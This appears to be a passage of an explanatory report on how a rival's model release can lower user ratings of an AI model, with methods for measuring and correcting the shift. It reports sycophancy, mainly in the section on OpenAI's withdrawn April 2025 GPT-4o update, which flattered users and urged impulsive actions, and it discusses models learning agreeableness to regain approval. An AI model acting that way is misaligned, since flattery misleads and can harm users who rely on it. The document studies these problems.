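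A complaint can also carry more information than a thumbs-down. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in its earlier answer. Training then discourages the words that became less likely. If someone who asked for "yes" or "no" complains about a full sentence, the method mainly discourages the extra words. Stricter users would complain more often, but the model could still learn from their messages what to fix. The researchers trained models on about 14,000 logged conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Most test scores improved, although one small model got worse at hard prompts. The researchers didn't test whether complaints change after users try a rival model.

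### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI, the update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. In the company's early assessment, these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Thumbs feedback probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

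Other parts of the system may have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's words. OpenAI first changed this instruction, then began restoring the old model the next day. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

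Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the update, and the company released it. Random assignment would have kept a rival's release from biasing that result, but it couldn't show whether the answers users liked were good for them.

In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention competitors or changing standards, or describe any correction for them. It also doesn't say what period the thumbs ratings came from or how it turned them into a reward. If the ratings covered many months and several versions, the update was more exposed to the error in the July and October example than if they were recent.

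Asking users to choose between two answers removes the effect of each user's own standard, but not of a preference for agreeable or flattering answers. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on side-by-side choices that ChatGPT offered users millions of times a day, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; reproduced in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). People who worked on the model told the reporters that early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected in anonymous voting on LMArena. Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

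### Agreeableness as a way to regain approval

The alignment concern is that a company whose ratings fall because a rival is more capable may recover them by making its model more agreeable. Changing a model's tone is much faster and cheaper than closing a capability gap, which can take months of research and an expensive training run. Meta's strongest setting raised the log-odds of a heart by about 0.25, mainly by making the tone more cheerful, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. That increase is nearly half the 0.54 that the company in the July and October example would need to recover, although hearts and thumbs are different signals.

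A general fall in ratings doesn't by itself make training favour agreeableness over capability. If the reward is a log-odds score, a warmer tone that added 0.25 before the rival's release still adds 0.25, and so does a gain in accuracy that previously added the same amount. If the reward is the probability of a thumbs-up, a small improvement adds about 31% more reward when approval is 70% than when it is 80%, whether the improvement is in tone or accuracy.

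Another factor has to decide the outcome. Demanding users may leave, so that people who mainly want reassurance supply more of the ratings, a possibility raised by Anthropic's data on Claude. Or the company may give user feedback more weight because it is falling behind its competitors.

There is some evidence for the second. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on the LMArena leaderboard. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that the Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by the third-quarter results. Altman declared a "code red" and told staff that the top priority was to improve the models through "better use of user signals". He also said OpenAI should top rankings such as LMArena. Schechner and colleagues report that earlier training on these signals had greatly increased ChatGPT's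 daily users.

The memo shows that a rival's progress led OpenAI's management to seek more from user feedback, but not that the resulting models were more sycophantic. OpenAI said that it had changed its training after the 2025 incident to keep feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review and safety systems. The memo also concerned a loss of users and rank, and the reporting doesn't mention a fall in thumbs ratings.

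Competition may also make agreeableness less effective. Someone who can paste a flattering but wrong answer into another assistant is more likely to discover the mistake. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that games its reward is less likely to succeed with people doing real work than in a simulated test. Their argument is more convincing for code than for relationship advice, which is harder to check and on which the rival model may be just as agreeable.

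Meta's and OpenAI's experience supports the claim that training on users' approval can make a model more agreeable without making it more capable. The claim that a rival's release can trigger this by lowering ratings is an inference, and these companies have published no comparison that would test it. A company could test it by training two copies of the same model with the same method, one on ratings from just before a rival's release and one on ratings from just after, and comparing how often each endorses users' false statements.

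## How to measure the shift and correct for it

When a company's ratings fall after a rival's release, it needs to know how much of the fall came from its own model. Users probably can't report how their standards have changed, but the company can track how they rate something that stays the same.

### Frozen reference models

The most direct method is to keep an old version running, send it a small random share of requests, and track both models' ratings. The old version hasn't changed, so if its ratings fall, the users or their questions probably have. The company can then subtract that fall from any fall in the live model's ratings.

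Chen and colleagues tested a correction of this kind on Arena's votes, which had grown steadily harsher towards frozen models. For each of eighteen models, they used only the battles without that model to estimate how harsh voters were each month. They then subtracted this estimate from the verdicts in the model's own battles. This cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a significant downward trend, so the correction is more reliable on average than for any particular model.

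Suppose a company randomly assigns users to its live model or a frozen one, and a rival then releases a stronger model.

| | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live model | 78% | 71% | −7 | −0.37 |
| Frozen model | 74% | 68% | −6 | −0.29 |
| Specific to the live model | | | −1 | −0.08 |

Most of the fall in the live model's ratings also appeared in the ratings of the frozen model, which hadn't changed. Only one point of the fall, or 0.08 in log-odds, is specific to the live model, and that could be chance. For a gap of 0.08 to exceed its margin of error, each model would need about 13,000 independent ratings in each period. If users rate 0.6% of answers, the frozen model would have to produce more than two million answers per period, which is expensive and gives many people a worse model. A smaller company could still show that the frozen model's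 ratings had fallen, since that takes only about 450 ratings in each period.

The subtraction is accurate only if whatever changed affected both models equally. If the rival is especially good at checking formulas, and the frozen model is worse at this than the live one, the frozen model's ratings will fall further and the correction will make the live model look better than it is. The frozen model also goes out of date. When users ask about recent events that aren't in its training data, its answers get worse, and the company will mistake some of the resulting drop in ratings for a rise in users' standards.

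The choice of users also matters. People who stay on the frozen model for months get used to it, while everyone else gets used to the live one. The company could give the frozen model to a new random sample of users each day, as Google's engineers did with adverts, but those users would notice the drop in quality from the live model. This does little harm if the drop stays constant, but it grows every time the company improves the live model.

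The company also has to check that the frozen model's behavior stays constant. On Arena, answers from the open-weight model Llama 3 70B grew about 6% longer each month, even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the opposing model and the length of the prompt. They suggest using saved answers to saved prompts as a stricter anchor, because this keeps the prompts fixed too. For paid annotators whose labels drift, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

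### Long-running holdbacks

A holdback keeps the same randomly chosen people on an older version while everyone else gets the updates. Because the product doesn't change for this group, the company can see who leaves after a rival's release and how those who stay rate it. Comparing the group with other users on the same day shows the combined effect of the company's updates.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It concludes that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment for checking whether short-term measures predict long-term results. But during a long experiment, engineers have to maintain the old version, and its users miss out on improvements. Long experiments may also be unnecessary for choosing between two versions, since Netflix found that decisions after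 two weeks would have matched decisions after two months in 95% of 200 tests. That finding doesn't show that users' standards were stable, because users can become stricter with both versions while the difference between them stays the same.

Holdbacks become harder to interpret the longer they run. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies often keep updating one of the groups, so the result reflects a sequence of changes. New users also arrive after the experiment starts, so the original group gradually stops resembling the product's current users. A company could reduce this problem by adding a random share of new users to the holdback each week.

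Holdbacks are also difficult to use with shared features. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that connect two people. Such a feature has to stay off for a pair if either person is in the holdback, so with a 10% holdback, everyone else loses the feature with about 10% of their contacts. An assistant that takes part in group chats would have the same problem.

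*SQR* (2018), a paper on how to expand online experiments safely, warns that companies learn nothing from most long-term holdouts. It recommends them only for a clear purpose, such as testing whether users will respond differently over time. Measuring the effect of rivals' releases would qualify, but the company has to set up the holdout before the release. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes a "backtest" as a check on a launch decision after a long period, and this can start at the launch.

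### Comparisons around a rival's release

A company without a holdback can compare ratings just before and just after a rival's release. This costs almost nothing, but it assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, and ratings often jump for no obvious reason. Chen and colleagues fitted separate trends to the three weeks on either side of 36 arbitrary dates on Arena. They found a statistically significant jump at 14% of those dates, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The company should check whether the change at a rival's release is large compared with changes on ordinary dates. The 5.0-point jump when GPT-4o arrived was about three times the average size at the arbitrary dates, though this doesn't prove that GPT-4o caused it.

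The comparison is more convincing if the rival's model reaches some users later than others. Suppose it is released in Canada in May and in Australia in July. Between April and June, the thumbs-up share of the company's unchanged assistant falls from 75% to 70% in Canada and from 80% to 78% in Australia. The log-odds fall by 0.25 in Canada and 0.12 in Australia, so the release appears to account for the difference of 0.13.

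This assumes that ratings in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The company can check whether they moved together in earlier months, but a school holiday in one country could still change who uses the assistant. Australians may also read about the new model or find a way to use it early, which would make its effect look smaller. If the rival instead releases the model to its paying subscribers first, the company can make the same comparison only if it knows which of its own users pay for the rival.

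### Ratings from the same users

A fall in the thumbs-up rate around a release date reflects both harsher judgment and changes in who rates. The company can separate the two by comparing each person's ratings before and after the release. This assumes that people keep asking similar questions and stay about as willing to rate answers.

The main drawback of comparing the same users over time is that most of the data becomes useless. Someone who asks 20 questions a month and has a 0.6% chance of rating each answer has an 11% chance of rating anything in a given month, and only about a 1% chance of doing so in both of two months. Frequent raters will therefore dominate the comparison. On Arena, the identifiers that Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month made up 6% of the total but accounted for 29% of the votes on frozen pairs. The comparison also omits everyone who left, so it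 will understate the rise in standards if the people whose standards rose most were the most likely to leave.

### Blind choices and acceptability

A company can measure a model's quality separately from users' standards by showing someone an answer from the live model and one from the frozen model without saying which is which. Chen and colleagues propose asking people which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. Only the judgment of acceptability depends on the person's standard.

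Suppose users choose the live model's answer 57% of the time both before and after a rival's release, but the share of answers they find acceptable falls from 75% to 68%. The live model has kept its lead, so users probably have higher standards or are asking harder questions. Repeating the test with saved prompts and answers would help show which.

Generating two answers doubles the computation and gives the user more to read. The method is also impractical for an agent that sends emails or edits files, since it can't easily do the same job twice.

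### Asking about other assistants

None of these methods shows which users have tried a rival, so a company could ask a random sample which other assistants they used in the past week, and ask again a month later. It could then compare how ratings changed among people who started using a rival and among those who didn't. The company should ask after the user has rated an answer, because a reminder of better models could lower the rating.

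Even repeated surveys don't show that the rival caused the change, since people may try a rival because they are already dissatisfied. People may also forget which assistants they used, or hide that they used them if their employer forbids outside tools.

For that reason, the company should tell people that it will link their survey answers to their ratings, and it should let them refuse without losing any features. The company needs only the name of the assistant and roughly how often someone used it, not their conversations with it. It can delete the individual records after calculating group averages. Tracking people's browsing or searching their pasted text for a rival's answers would be much more intrusive. Asking for consent could bias the results, though, because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

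A follow-up survey can also ask whether an answer turned out to be useful. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a judgment made at the moment of use can mislead when the consequences come later, and proposes collecting judgments over time.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have long had to deal with people who use the same scale differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) cites Amartya Sen's observation that Kerala has India's highest longevity but also its highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, where medical facilities are poor, has one of the lowest rates of self-reported illness.

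Their solution is to have people rate fixed examples, called anchoring vignettes, on the same scale they use to rate themselves. In a survey about political influence, respondents first say how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. Then they answer the same question about several fictional people who lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to help and is likely to win, while Moses can't vote and suffers in silence. Because every respondent reads the same descriptions, differences in their ratings of Alison and Moses show that they use the scale differently.

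An AI company could ask users to rate their own answer from 1 to 5, then rate three saved answers in random order.

| Answer | Rating in July | Rating in October |
|---|---|---|
| Weak saved answer | 2 | 1 |
| Adequate saved answer | 3 | 2 |
| Answer to the user's own question | 4 | 3 |
| Excellent saved answer | 5 | 4 |

The user's rating of the assistant's answer has fallen from 4 to 3, but the answer still ranks between the adequate and excellent examples. The user has become stricter, and the assistant's quality has probably stayed about the same.

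King and colleagues make two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people apply the scale to themselves in the same way as to the examples. AI users might violate it by rating answers about their own work more strictly than answers about a stranger's spreadsheet. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone perceives an example in the same way, apart from random error. It would fail if people who had used a rival model noticed a mistake in a saved answer that others missed.

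Vignettes also make a survey longer, and users may remember the saved answers if they see them too often. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* offers ways to choose the most informative vignettes and reduce the cost. Researchers still use the technique. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), for example, uses it to control for how people apply a 0–10 scale. A company probably can't save money by correcting for age or background instead, since *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) found that differences in how people use scales are largely individual.

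### Time and user terms in a reward model

A company that has already collected ratings over many months can try to remove the shift during training. It can fit a reward model of the form

log-odds of a thumbs-up = s + u + m

Here s is the score for the prompt and answer, u is how lenient the user is, and m is how lenient users are that month. After fitting the model, the company uses only s as the reward. Any general rise in standards should lower m rather than s.

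This works only if shared raters or model versions link the months. In the earlier example, version A had a thumbs-up share of 80% in July and version B had 70% in October. If different people rated them and the company has no other ratings, stricter raters and a worse model explain the drop equally well. October ratings of A would let the company tell the two apart.

| Version A's share in October | Effect of the month | Version B compared with A |
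|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.54 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 0 | −0.54 |

A frozen reference model is therefore useful for training as well as monitoring, because it gives the reward model the overlap it needs.

Recommendation systems provide a precedent. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, analysed more than 100 million film ratings from about half a million Netflix customers. The average rating jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004. Koren also points out that a person who once used three stars to mean "neutral" may later use them to mean "dissatisfied".

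Koren's basic prediction adds a user term and a film term to the overall average. If the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe rates 0.3 below average, the prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. Koren then lets the user term, the film term and each user's tastes change over time. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) notes that accounts can also change hands. A family that shares one AI subscription could look like a single user with erratic standards.

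A single leniency term for each user may not be enough, because users may also disagree about which models are better. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active Arena users and found that their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. A different ranking method gave 0.43, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from the method and from having few votes per person.

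### Old ratings and recent ones

It may be easier to give old ratings less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for Direct Preference Optimization. Their method multiplies the weight of each choice between two responses by a factor γ for every time step since the choice was made. With γ = 0.95, a choice ten steps older than the newest has about 60% of the newest one's weight. In tests with simulated changes in preferences, the method did much better than methods that ignored time, and it matched the standard method when preferences stayed the same.

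Koren similarly gave older Netflix ratings less weight, but found that predictions were most accurate with no discount. Old ratings still contained useful information about people's tastes, and each person had too few ratings to discard any. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from Son and colleagues. In their simulations, the answers people preferred changed, so old choices could be wrong for current users, whereas much of what Netflix customers liked stayed the same.

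Discounting also doesn't solve the problem with thumbs ratings. If the reward model can tell version A's style from B's, halving the weight of July's ratings doesn't change its best-fitting scores of 1.39 for A and 0.85 for B, because A's ratings still come from more lenient users.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) handles changing standards by comparing ratings only within short periods. People scored an AI system continuously as it carried out a task, and the method turned every ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, into 45 paired comparisons. It ignored differences smaller than 5% of the scale. Developers of an AI assistant could pair a liked and a disliked answer from the same user on the same afternoon, but users give thumbs so rarely that few such pairs would exist, and the disliked answer may have been to a harder question.

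*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes showing the reward model recent examples of people's preferences so it can infer what they want now without retraining. In theory, people's response times help it infer this correctly. For thumbs ratings, the examples would have to show whether a user had become stricter or started to want something different.

### Weighting for who rates

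Users rate only a small share of answers, and a month term doesn't correct for this. The usual remedy is inverse-probability weighting, which divides each rating by the chance that an answer of its kind receives one. If users rate 0.5% of coding answers and 1% of writing answers, each coding rating stands for 200 answers and each writing rating for 100. This corrects for a shortage of coding ratings, but it assumes that within each category, pleased and displeased users are equally likely to rate an answer.

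Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They sorted about 10,000 AI answers into 18 topics, treated GPT-4's quality scores as the truth, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to respond when dissatisfied.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 62.5% | – |
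| Raw thumbs-up share | 26.2% | 36 |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | 25 |
| Model with assumptions about who clicks | 54.8% | 8 |

Weighting by topic fails because the same clicks can have different explanations. In the first section's example, users liked 70% of the answers but were twice as likely to click on the ones they disliked. The company would have received the same 70 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down if users had liked 54% of the answers and been equally likely to click whether or not they liked the answer. In their best model, Morandi and Viswanathan choose between such explanations by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so.

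They argue that companies can get these figures from their own feedback. But the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on both how many users are satisfied and who clicks. When the simulated users were equally likely to click either way, the model's error was 12.5 points, while ordinary weighting was almost exact. A rival's release could change clicking habits and make last month's assumptions wrong. The model's 95% interval also ran from 38% to 72%, which is too wide to detect a shift of a few points. Asking a random sample of users for a rating would give better evidence about the people who never click.

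### Whether to correct at all

Correcting for users' higher standards makes sense when a company wants to know whether its model has changed. An engineer looking for a faulty update needs to compare ratings against a fixed standard, and the effect of a rival's release on those ratings is noise. The correction also makes sense when a reward model would otherwise penalize a harmless style.

But users' standards can also rise because they have learned what an assistant can do. A programmer who has seen a rival's model test its own code may now reasonably expect the same from other assistants. If the company removes the effect of that higher standard from its ratings, it can report steady quality while its users grow less satisfied.

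In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) examine the same problem in moral judgments. They repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some people had simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI should follow changes that come from reflection but not from fatigue or inattention. They also found that choices alone often can't show why someone changed. Thumbs contain even less information than these choices.

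For training, it helps to know whether the change affects all answers or only some. A company can correct for a general rise in strictness and lose little information about which answers are better. If users have started to prefer different answers, the company should usually keep that change, after checking with blind tests that users aren't just responding to a rival's formatting.

Chen and colleagues recommend that platforms report two measures, one using a fixed standard and one using the current standard. In the earlier example, the company would add the 0.29 drop in the frozen model's log-odds back to the live model's log-odds.

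| Measure | Before the rival's release | After | What it tells the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current standard | 78% | 71% | How satisfied the people rating are now |
| Earlier standard | 78% | 77% | Whether the model itself has changed |

A company that saw only the 71% might search for a fault that doesn't exist, while seeing only the 77% might keep it from noticing that users now want more than its model can do.

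### An experiment to measure the effect directly

The size of a rival's effect on ratings remains unknown, but Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to measure it. Researchers would randomly assign people to work with a stronger or a weaker AI on matched tasks, then have everyone judge the same saved pairs of answers. Participants would choose the better answer in each pair, say whether each answer was acceptable, and repeat the judgments after a delay.

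Random assignment makes the groups alike, and both groups rate the same saved answers, so if people who had used the stronger AI accepted fewer of them, the experience must have made them stricter. The later session would show whether the effect lasts. Some saved answers should contain known flaws for participants to mark. If the group that used the stronger AI found more flaws, it was reading more closely, but if it found the same flaws and rejected more answers, it had raised its threshold for accepting an answer.

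The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 70% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,400 people per group if each judged one answer. If each judged 20 answers and the correlation between one person's judgments were 0.3, about 460 per group would be enough. Testing how the effect varies with the task or the length of exposure would require more people.

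Using a rival for an afternoon in a study still differs from choosing it for daily work. A longer study could offer a random half of an assistant's users a free month of a rival's product and, with users' consent, track both halves' ratings of the original assistant. Suppose 50% of those offered the free month used the rival, compared with 10% of the others, and approval was 2 percentage points lower in the group that got the offer. Dividing 2 points by 0.4, the difference in use, gives an estimated fall of 5 points among people who tried the rival because of the offer. This assumes the offer affected ratings only by leading people to use the rival, and the estimate would still need a correction for anyone who left or stopped rating during the month.
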